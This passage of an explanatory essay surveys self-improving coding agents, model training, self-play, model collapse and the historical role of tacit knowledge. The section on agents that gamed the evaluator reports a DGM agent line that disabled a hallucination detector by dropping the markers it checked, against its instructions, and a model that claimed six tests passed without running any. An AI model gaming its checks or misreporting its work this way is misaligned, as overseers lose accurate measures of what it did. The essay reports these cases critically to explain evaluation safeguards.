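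| Agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The SWE-bench Pro column favours the DGM and HGM because they used scores on those same 60 tasks to guide their search. On the other benchmarks, their large gains almost disappeared. ELITE's gain also shrank, although it never used any scores, so overfitting to the 60 tasks cannot be the whole explanation. The starting scaffold may have had problems that mattered more on SWE-bench Pro. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the HGM's gain transferred better. It improved by 8 points on Polyglot, compared with 11.3 for ELITE.

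In each round, another version of ELITE tested the seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. In its single run, it scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, the highest of any version, but it did worse than ordinary ELITE on the other two benchmarks.

ELITE replaces some of the testing with a partial understanding of the code, but that understanding has clear limits. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed most closely, seven copies passed the checks in the first successful round. Six of them later solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the tasks, while the seventh solved only 3.3%. ELITE also needed the simple checks, without which the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the starting agent, and did much worse on the other two benchmarks.

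Most of the improvement in that run came early. The first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and four more raised it to 86.7%, with two drops along the way. In another experiment, starting with an established scaffold and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the first accepted change raised the score only from 71.7% to 73.3%, and by the sixth it had reached 83.3%. Quick early gains may therefore be partly due to how crude the starting scaffold was.

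### Agents that gamed the evaluator

An edit can also raise the score by interfering with the evaluator's measurement. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the DGM to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none of them.

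To detect this, the researchers made the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn one point for avoiding these imitations and another for using tools in every call to the model.

One line of agents scored 1.67 by making real progress, such as removing invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it stopped adding the markers that the detector looked for, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer find them. The agents could not see the detector's code during this experiment. This kind of gaming happened more often when they could.

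New tasks would not have exposed the trick, because the same broken detector would have scored them. Someone had to look at the change and understand what the markers were for. Held-out tasks, which the search never uses, still protect well against luck and against edits that suit only the tasks it does use. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a later system, AIDE², that therefore keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

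The DGM's main experiments carried a related risk. When o1 proposed an improvement, it could see the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have suggested code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

The archive also records which agent produced each version and what changed, so researchers can undo a bad edit by returning to an earlier version. ELITE has a simpler form of rollback: it keeps the current agent whenever its replacement fails the checks. In the run described above, five of the ten rounds ended without a replacement. Neither method helps if nobody notices the damage, and an agent that has disabled its detector looks better than the version before it.

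The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves part of its evaluator together with the coding agent. This part is an AI reviewer agent that gives feedback on each Polyglot task before the full test. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* describes this feedback as an addition to the full Polyglot test, so the system still depends on a benchmark that people wrote.

### Sharing what different agents have learned

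In the DGM, each line of agents works alone. If one line develops a better editor and another finds a good way to check its answers, neither can use the other's discovery. Avida's programs had the same limitation.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, February 2026) added this kind of sharing to self-editing agents. The system chooses two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and solve different tasks from the others in the archive. Each parent contributes its past edits, plus the log, attempted solution and result from a task it failed. Each parent can use all of this material when it edits itself to produce one child.

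Weng and colleagues compared the system with a version of the DGM that did not share information, giving both the same models and about the same number of new agents. The system's final score was 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the DGM version, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. When the researchers introduced bugs into the scaffolds, agents that shared information repaired them in an average of 1.4 rounds, while agents that did not took 5.

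The system that shared information started at 20.0% on SWE-bench Verified and rose 51 points, but that rise combines a better scaffold with a better model. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run, and on Polyglot they switched halfway through. A faster rise late in a run therefore does not by itself show that self-improvement is speeding up. The gap between the two systems is better evidence that sharing helps, since both used the same models.

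### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM assumes that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at improving itself. This is plausible when the task is coding, but an agent that learned to write better poems would not necessarily become better at editing its own code. The DGM also cannot change the procedure that turns failures into requests for improvement.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system without this restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. One part performs the task, and the other edits the whole program, including itself. The model's weights and the tests remain fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

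On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, rising from 14.0% to 34.0% on 50 tasks, although nobody had designed their improvement procedure specifically for coding. Zhang and colleagues also had them predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and write the scoring rule used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the rule was meant to make the robot walk forward, but the final test required a new rule that would get its body as high off the ground as possible.

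On paper review, the hyperagents' typical test score was 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original DGM and 0.59 for a version the researchers had adapted by hand. On the robot task, the hyperagents scored 0.372 and the adapted DGM scored 0.348. The differences between the hyperagents and the adapted DGM were not statistically significant over five runs on either task, so the two performed roughly equally.

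The hyperagents' starting score for paper review was also 0, because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format. There were only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one in the right format would have scored at least 0.5. The starting score of 0 therefore makes the improvement look larger than it was.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the editing part had improved by moving hyperagents from these two kinds of task to a new one, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They kept the editing part fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much it could improve the part that did the grading. The original editing part typically didn't improve it at all, while the evolved ones improved it a lot. When they separated the two parts, nearly all of the benefit came from the editing part. Its improvements included a lasting memory and a way to track which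 changes had worked.

This is more direct evidence of recursive self-improvement than a rising task score, because it measures how good the system is at finding improvements. However, the first agent on the mathematics task had again failed to use the required format, so some of the advantage may have come from an editing part that had already learned to deal with that problem. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

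### Whether the gains compound

An agent's benchmark scores can level off even while it is still getting better at improving itself. Suppose an agent starts by solving 20% of its tasks, and each round of editing fixes a tenth of the remaining failures. The first round adds 8 percentage points, but the twentieth adds only about 1, even though the agent is just as good at finding fixes as before. Scores cannot go above 100%, so every curve must flatten eventually. A rising score also doesn't prove that the agent is getting better at improving itself, since an editor that never changes can keep making useful edits for a while.

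In the DGM experiments, gains tapered off quickly when the first agent made every edit, while the full system kept improving for longer. This suggests some compounding within 80 rounds, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. Comparing the DGM with the HGM doesn't settle the question for either system, because the comparison mainly covers their final scores and speed. The results with shared information show that agents can build on one another's work, but they don't show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

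Critics such as Bentley object that feedback-driven improvement is old and is not the hard part. They are right that it is old, since researchers were evolving computer programs by the 1980s and Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm dates from the 1990s. The DGM's basic loop also takes only about a dozen lines to write. The system's ability to propose sensible edits comes from models that companies had already trained, and people wrote the tests used to judge the results.

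Despite this objection, the design of the loop still matters. With the same model, the system gained 30 points on SWE-bench when it kept an archive and made almost no progress without one. A better model may also still need a better scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor until it had the evolved scaffold.

Still, all the systems from the DGM onwards are built around models they cannot change. A better scaffold can help a model use its abilities, but if an agent needs a more capable model, someone else has to train it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future DGM could rewrite the training program and produce a new model for itself. They did not try this because training models takes a lot of compute and would have made the experiment much more complicated.

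## How machine learning improves models that no one can fully explain

Training the model inside such an agent is also a search, but it calculates which changes should reduce the model's error, whereas Avida's mutations are random. Take a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. For an input of 2, the correct output is 10. If *w* is 3, the output is 6, and the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error, which is how fast the error changes as *w* changes. At *w* = 3, raising *w* lowers the error at a rate of 16 per unit. The training program raises *w* by a small fraction of that rate, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The output becomes 7.6 and the error 5.76. More steps like this bring *w* close to 5.

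A language model's error is larger when it gave a lower probability to the word that actually came next. A computer can calculate the slope of the error for every weight together, using a few times the computation needed to run the model once. The slopes predict how a very small change to any weight will affect the error on the examples used to calculate them. They give only a very limited causal understanding, because they go out of date after every adjustment to the weights and don't explain why a change has its effect. The builders choose the network's layout, the examples, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they don't write the solution that training produces.

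### Designs chosen by trial

The builders' own choices also rest largely on experiment. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of various sizes and fitted a formula to their final errors:

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

where *L* is the average error, *N* the number of weights, and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Formulas like this are called scaling laws. According to this one, doubling the number of weights cuts the middle term by about 21%, whatever the starting size. The team concluded that companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. It then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which beat an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

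DeepMind's formula was useful for planning, but the team got its numbers by fitting a curve, as an engineer might for the drag on a ship's hull. Two years earlier, OpenAI had published its own fit and recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, refitted DeepMind's data and got 0.37 instead of 0.28 for the second exponent. A scaling law also predicts only a model's average error, which is a poor guide to whether the model will be able to do a particular task.

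In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, then at Google, was unusually frank about how little theory lay behind a successful design. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains blocks that multiply their input by one table of weights, set negative results to zero, and multiply the result by a second table. Shazeer added a third table that produces another set of numbers from the same input. The block multiplies the two sets entry by entry, so each number in one set scales, or gates, a number in the other. He made the tables smaller to keep the total number of weights and calculations the same.

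The best gated version reduced the error on held-out text from 1.677 to 1.633. Replacing the step that removes negative numbers with a smoother function, without adding a gate, gave 1.679 or 1.683, while adding a gate without either function gave 1.648. Most of the gain therefore came from the gate. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the success to "divine benevolence".

Other researchers repeated the trial and confirmed the result. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes in one set-up, and the same gated version lowered the final error from the ordinary design's 1.865 to 1.807. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automatic search, did slightly worse than the ordinary design, with a final error of 1.890.

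Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly explained why gating helps. Its explanation uses the condition number, κ, which is large when the error is very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A step small enough to be safe in the steep directions then makes little progress in the flat ones. In the worst case, each step leaves a fraction 1 − 1/κ of the error, so getting down to 1% of the initial error takes about 458 steps if κ is 100, but only 44 if κ is 10. Lyu and colleagues proved that gating lowers κ in two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions. In experiments that included larger networks, gated models learned faster than ungated ones, but the gap between error on training data and error on new data was about the same for both. The proof doesn't cover the deep networks that companies use, and most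 open language models already had gates by the time it appeared.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award speech at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made real advances, such as in metallurgy and glassmaking, but he wanted systems that affect health care or public debate to rest on verified knowledge. One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Almost everyone used it because it sped up training. The usual explanation was that it reduced shifts in the range of those numbers, but Rahimi complained that there was hardly any evidence for this.

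Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He pointed out that people had built telescopes and steam engines before they had theories of optics and thermodynamics. He also warned that insisting on theory had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than a decade, even though they worked.

Later research on batch normalisation partly supports both LeCun and Rahimi. In 2018 a group at MIT added noise that made the shifts larger, and the networks still trained well. The method had worked even though the accepted explanation was apparently wrong, like many of the theories that participants passed on in the wheel experiment. This fits LeCun's view of how engineering advances. But a wrong explanation doesn't help anyone tell when such a method is about to fail, which was Rahimi's main concern.

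Theory has since made some design choices more predictable. The best size for a training step changes as a network gets wider, so builders used to run expensive trials on large models. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI worked out mathematically how to adjust such settings for width. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published model of that size. The tuning took about 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

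Interpretability research examines trained weights to find out what they compute. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. The network converted the numbers to angles and combined them with trigonometry. Large models are much harder to explain. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced part of the computation in one of the company's models and found that, when writing a rhyming couplet, the model had often selected the rhyming word before starting the line. Changing the internal signal for that word changed the line, which is good evidence that the signal caused the model to write the line as it did. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So far, this kind of work has mostly explained existing models and has contributed less to the design of new ones.

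### Learning from checked output

A model can also learn from examples it produces itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess by playing itself, without any human games. Its network took a position and gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, AlphaZero used both to guide a search through about 800 continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network alone. The training program therefore adjusted the network's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the move the search selected and its estimate closer to the game's result. The improved network then guided a stronger search. After about four hours on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its full training run took nine hours and 44 million games.

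Language models can do something similar when a program can check their answers. In the Self-Taught Reasoner of 2022, a model wrote out its reasoning for multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. When it failed, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. After several rounds, it scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained on the answers alone. However, the researchers checked only the final answer, so with five options, flawed reasoning that ended in a random guess had a one-in-five chance of entering the training data.

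Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses failed attempts as well as successful ones. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, published in January 2025, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program marks each one. Each attempt then gets a score equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successes score +1.73 and the failures −0.58. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. R1-Zero's success rate on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without the model being shown any worked solutions during this stage.

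If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them, just as the Avida populations got no help when only EQU earned a bonus. It is therefore unclear whether such training can teach a model anything it could not already do occasionally. In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University found that the original models often solved more problems than the trained ones when both were allowed hundreds of attempts per problem. That suggests training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia reported that longer training on more varied problems did produce solutions that the original model never found.

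### The gap between generating and verifying

When no outside check is available, a model may have to judge its own answers. One method is to have the model attempt a question several times and train it on the most common answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that agreement can serve as a training signal. The method helps if the model's mistakes are scattered, but if its most common answer is wrong, training on it will reinforce the mistake.

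How much a model can gain from training on its own filtered answers depends on the generation-verification gap, which *Mind the Gap* (2024) treats as the improvement in a model's output when the model's own judgments filter or reweight it. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and on review accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. The gap is 24 percentage points, and a model that learned to answer exactly like the accepted examples would improve by that much. If the original model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the accepted set would still be 40% right, and training on it would not improve accuracy.

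The gap also tends to close as the model learns. Suppose the review is a fixed rule that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. After one round of perfect learning, the model produces only answers that the rule accepts, so the rule can't remove any of the remaining errors and progress stops at 64%. Real models don't learn so perfectly, but *Mind the Gap* reports experiments in which the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. On trivia questions, it was under 1% from the start.

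More recent measurements show that models can recognise facts they cannot produce, but only under some conditions. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer, and enough training usually closed this gap. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to recognise them.

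Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models. They asked about stock prices, which many sources report, basketball scores, and winning lottery numbers, which few sources repeat. The models could neither state nor recognise facts with very little coverage. They could recognise but not state facts with more coverage, and could do both when coverage was plentiful. Reviewing its own factual answers therefore helps a model most with facts it can recognise but not state. A model can also accept outdated answers in its review. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one.

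Training a model to give better answers may not make it equally good at checking them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to solve problems did not improve as much at checking their own solutions, whereas training them to check also made them better at solving. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), the size of any gap between the two skills depends on the problem's difficulty and the abilities of both the generator and the verifier, and models tend to favour their own output. A loop that trains only the generator could therefore leave the verifier too weak to find the remaining mistakes.

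### Model collapse

If a model trains on its own unfiltered output, its errors can build up over successive rounds. The simplest case uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). The variance starts at 1, and two steps are then repeated.

1. Draw 100 random samples from the current curve.
2. Fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, meaning the curve that makes those samples most probable. Its mean is the average of the samples, and its variance is their average squared distance from that mean.

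The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With *n* samples the average shrinkage is a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*, which here is 0.99. After 100 rounds, the average variance is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so about 37% of the original variance is left. A few lucky runs pull that average up. In a typical run only about 13% remains.

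Dividing by 99 instead of 100 in step 2 corrects the bias, so the variance averaged over all possible runs stays at 1. But a typical run still loses almost two-thirds of its variance in 100 rounds, while a few runs end with a very large variance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with a fixed number of samples the variance eventually goes to zero even with this correction. They called the general process model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, because a word or event missing from one round's samples can't come back in the next.

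Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted the real articles noticeably worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, its predictions worsened only slightly.

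How quickly this happens depends on the amount of data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that in a simple model of word frequencies, the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original data. By their formula, a word that appeared 10 times has at least a 10% chance of surviving 100 rounds, and one that appeared 1,000 times is almost certain to survive.

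Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that these experiments mostly threw away the old data each round, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When they replaced the previous data with each model's stories, the error rose with every generation. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals, the error stayed level or fell.

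They also proved a result for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If each round's data replace the last, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, it is

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²

times the first-round error, which never exceeds about 1.64. In round *i* the new data make up only 1/*i* of the total, so their noise matters less and less. After 100 rounds the error is 100 times the first-round error with replacement, and 1.63 times with accumulation.

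Keeping all the old samples helps in the same way when the model is a bell curve. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) show that if the process starts with 100 real measurements and keeps every sample, the average fitted variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if all the data added later is synthetic.

Keeping the old data reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on images of faces, error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that adding large amounts of synthetic data gives a worse final model than using real data alone, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that keeping the old data only delays collapse. Researchers disagree partly because some use "collapse" for any lasting loss and others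 only for errors that grow without limit.

### Where new information enters

In the bell-curve example, no new data enters after the start, so nothing corrects the sampling errors. Accumulation keeps the original information in use but cannot add to it. Turgeman and Tirer show that if every batch includes a fixed share of new real data, however small, the fitted curve eventually converges on the true one, even if nobody can tell which samples are real. Convergence can take much longer when more than half of each batch is synthetic.

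Checking a model's output can also add information. The collapse experiments used unfiltered output, whereas R1-Zero's training used a program that marked every attempt. Like the rewards and punishments for Turing's child machine, each mark conveys little information, averaging about 0.08 bits if only one attempt in 100 passes. A person can do the checking instead. EURISKO, an early-1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

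AlphaZero's case is a little different because the rules of chess determine the result of every game. Through self-play, a computer could work out consequences of those rules that nobody had calculated, over millions of games and without any outside information. The same is true of mathematical proofs and many programming tasks. But a model can't calculate last week's lottery numbers or whether a new drug is safe. Someone has to look up the numbers or run the trial, and a model can't learn from the results until then.

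## Where missing understanding stops or spoils improvement

Shazeer's gates improved language models for six years before anyone could even partly explain why. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that progress made without understanding why something works tends to run out.

### Techniques that stall

Mokyr (2007), in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic Growth*, calls the knowledge behind a technique its epistemic base and says these bases were very narrow before about 1750. People made iron without metallurgy and dyes without organic chemistry. They could still invent by trial and error or by luck, but the many small improvements that should follow an invention came slowly and cost more. Someone who doesn't know why a device works has trouble repairing it or adapting it to a new use, and will waste time on changes that can't work.

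Mokyr's example is the fifteenth century, which produced the printing press, the three-masted ship and cast iron. Each settled into a standard design and then improved very slowly. He thinks progress on the steam engines and cotton machinery of the late eighteenth century could have slowed in the same way if people had not learned more about why the machines worked. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, describes Mokyr's claim as being that a feedback loop between theoretical and applied knowledge turned positive in the eighteenth century.

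The fifteenth-century example shows a slowdown after inventions that nobody could explain, but it doesn't show that missing knowledge caused the slowdown. A design can also stop changing because it is good enough for its users, or because alternatives cost too much to try.

The steam engine seems at first sight to be a counterexample. In 1718 Henry Beighton published a table of the cylinder sizes a steam pump needed to raise a given amount of water from a given depth. Engineers used such tables throughout the eighteenth century, long before scientists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr’s economy of ideas*, an essay that takes Mokyr's side, reports that most historians of science credit the engine to tinkering rather than theory.

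Mokyr himself counts the tables as part of the epistemic base, since people could rely on them without knowing the underlying cause. That makes his argument more plausible but also harder to refute, because nearly every successful technique relies on some regularity that people had noticed. Like a scaling law, Beighton's table let an engineer predict what a larger cylinder would do, but not what a new kind of engine would do.

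The French engineer Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that the temperatures between which an engine works limit how much of its heat it can turn into work. In modern thermodynamics, the largest possible share is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h and *T*c are the hot and cold temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C (373 K) and surroundings at 20 °C (293 K), the limit is about 21%, however well the engine is built. An engineer close to that limit knows to stop refining the piston and try hotter steam.

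People can use a technique without understanding it, as a programmer uses a compiler, but inventing one that way is harder. In *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Mokyr (1999) says there is no chance that people with no knowledge of electronics or computer science would ever build a laptop. He also thinks lucky inventions become less likely as the problem gets more complex and as people use up the ones available.

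### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

Electronic engineers keep their circuits understandable by limiting how the parts can affect one another. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes what happened when Adrian Thompson removed those limits and used selection to design a circuit.

He used a 100-cell corner of a chip that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock to time the tones with, and one cycle of either tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long as a cell takes to respond.

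A program began with 50 random strings, tested each on the real chip for about five seconds, and bred the next 50 mostly from the better ones. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, so a circuit that separated the tones even slightly got some credit. Earlier attempts that checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold had failed. After two or three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible mistakes.

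Thompson then fixed the outputs of cells at 0 or 1 to find which ones the circuit could work without. It needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. He suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic effects, but he did not find out which.

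During the search, the chip had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. He later warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Each time, the output for one of the two tones began to flicker. He also loaded the circuit into a different part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The 1996 paper reports no test on a second chip, although people often say the circuit failed on every other chip.

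The circuit had evolved with only two frequencies, but it also gave the right steady output for anything above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz. Unlike the coding agent that disabled its detector, it had not gamed its evaluator. But nobody could tell from the wiring diagram which changes would stop it working. The score rewarded any behaviour that separated the tones, including behaviour that depended on the temperature of the room. A human designer would probably have used more cells, but would have let them interact only through their wires, and could then have worked out what a warmer chip would do.

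### What programmers know about a program

A program's surroundings change, as when a government rewrites its tax rules or a company buys a competitor. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues that adapting a program to such changes takes knowledge that its text cannot hold. He calls this knowledge the program's theory. Someone who has it can explain how the program relates to the world and why each part is the way it is, and can see how best to fit in a change.

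In one of his cases, a group of programmers, group A, had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full source code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. Several of its main proposals still ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but so many additions surrounded it that it was no longer useful.

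Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently to requests for changes. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and advised new teams to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

AI systems are now a test of this claim, because they work mainly from text. Airbnb reported in 2025 that it had used AI models to convert nearly 3,500 test files from one testing tool to another in six weeks, a job it had expected to take engineers a year and a half. In February 2026 Andreas Kling, who founded the Ladybird web browser project, described using AI agents to translate part of the browser from C++ into another language, Rust. The translation came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, and its output was identical to that of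 the old code.

These results are impressive, but people who knew the code directed both projects. A translation also avoids what Naur thought was the hard part, deciding how the program should respond to a new demand. It only has to preserve what the program does, so developers can check the new version against the old one.

Everyday maintenance is a better test. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its code changes as written by AI. After developers started using AI tools, they submitted about 44% more changes in projects begun since 2022, but only 12% more in older projects, an increase that could have been chance. This difference is consistent with AI tools doing worse where the code depends on old decisions that nobody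 wrote down. However, the newer projects also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations.

Developers are also turning tacit knowledge (what they know but had never put into words) into standards and background material for AI tools, according to a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026). Group B had plenty of documentation but overlooked what mattered in it, which suggests that writing knowledge down won't capture everything.

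But Naur's "strictly impossible" now looks too strong. He defined a theory by what its owner can do, such as explain the program, answer questions about it and modify it well. A system that could reliably do those things from the text would recover most of what he cared about, even though he believed only people could have a theory.

### How skills disappear

If some knowledge exists only in people, it can vanish when they die or leave. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that a small population can lose skills this way even if everyone tries to keep them. In his model, each of the *N* members of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Results also vary, through luck and experiment, with a spread of β, so a few learners may do better than the person they copied.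 The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = −α + β(ln *N* + 0.577)

where 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the assumed shape of the variation. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having the best of *N* results to copy next time, and it grows only slowly with *N*. Skill improves when *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, a little over 80 people are enough, but if it is nine times β, the population needs about 4,550.

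Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people, who used far fewer kinds of tool than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania's older sites but not in those from the last few thousand years, and the islanders had also stopped eating fish. Henrich concluded that after the separation Tasmania had too few people to keep up the most difficult skills.

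Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected this in 2016. They argued that the model links skill to population size only under implausible conditions. For instance, it assumes that everyone learns from the most skilled person in the population, whereas people in small societies learn many skills from their parents. If everyone learned from their parents, the best toolmaker would teach only his own children, and a larger population would bring little advantage. They also argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the model's predictions. Henrich and others replied that the relevant number is how many people exchange knowledge, and that a head count is a poor measure of it. The Tasmanian evidence is also hard to interpret, because giving up a tool or a food may be a sensible response to changed conditions.

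For software, the model applies more to programmers' skills than to the programs themselves. A computer copies a program without error, so α is practically zero for the text. But people still have to learn from one another how to change the program.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. After interviewing weapons designers, they concluded that the work depends on judgment that people develop by working with experienced designers and cannot get from drawings or computer programs. They suggested that if design and testing stopped for a generation, the world might partly "uninvent" the bomb, and anyone who wanted one would have to reinvent much of it. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had detailed information from spies about the American plutonium bomb, yet took about four years to explode its own version, at least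 as long as the Americans had taken. This is weak evidence by itself, since the Soviet project spent much of that time producing plutonium.

In the 2000s, American engineers had to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that was last produced in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived, and nearly all the experienced staff had left. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the new material had problems because modern methods removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The original process had depended on that impurity, but the people who ran it had not known this.

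### Learning and reviewing with AI

AI tools could cause a similar loss if people stopped learning the skills they need to check the tools' work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

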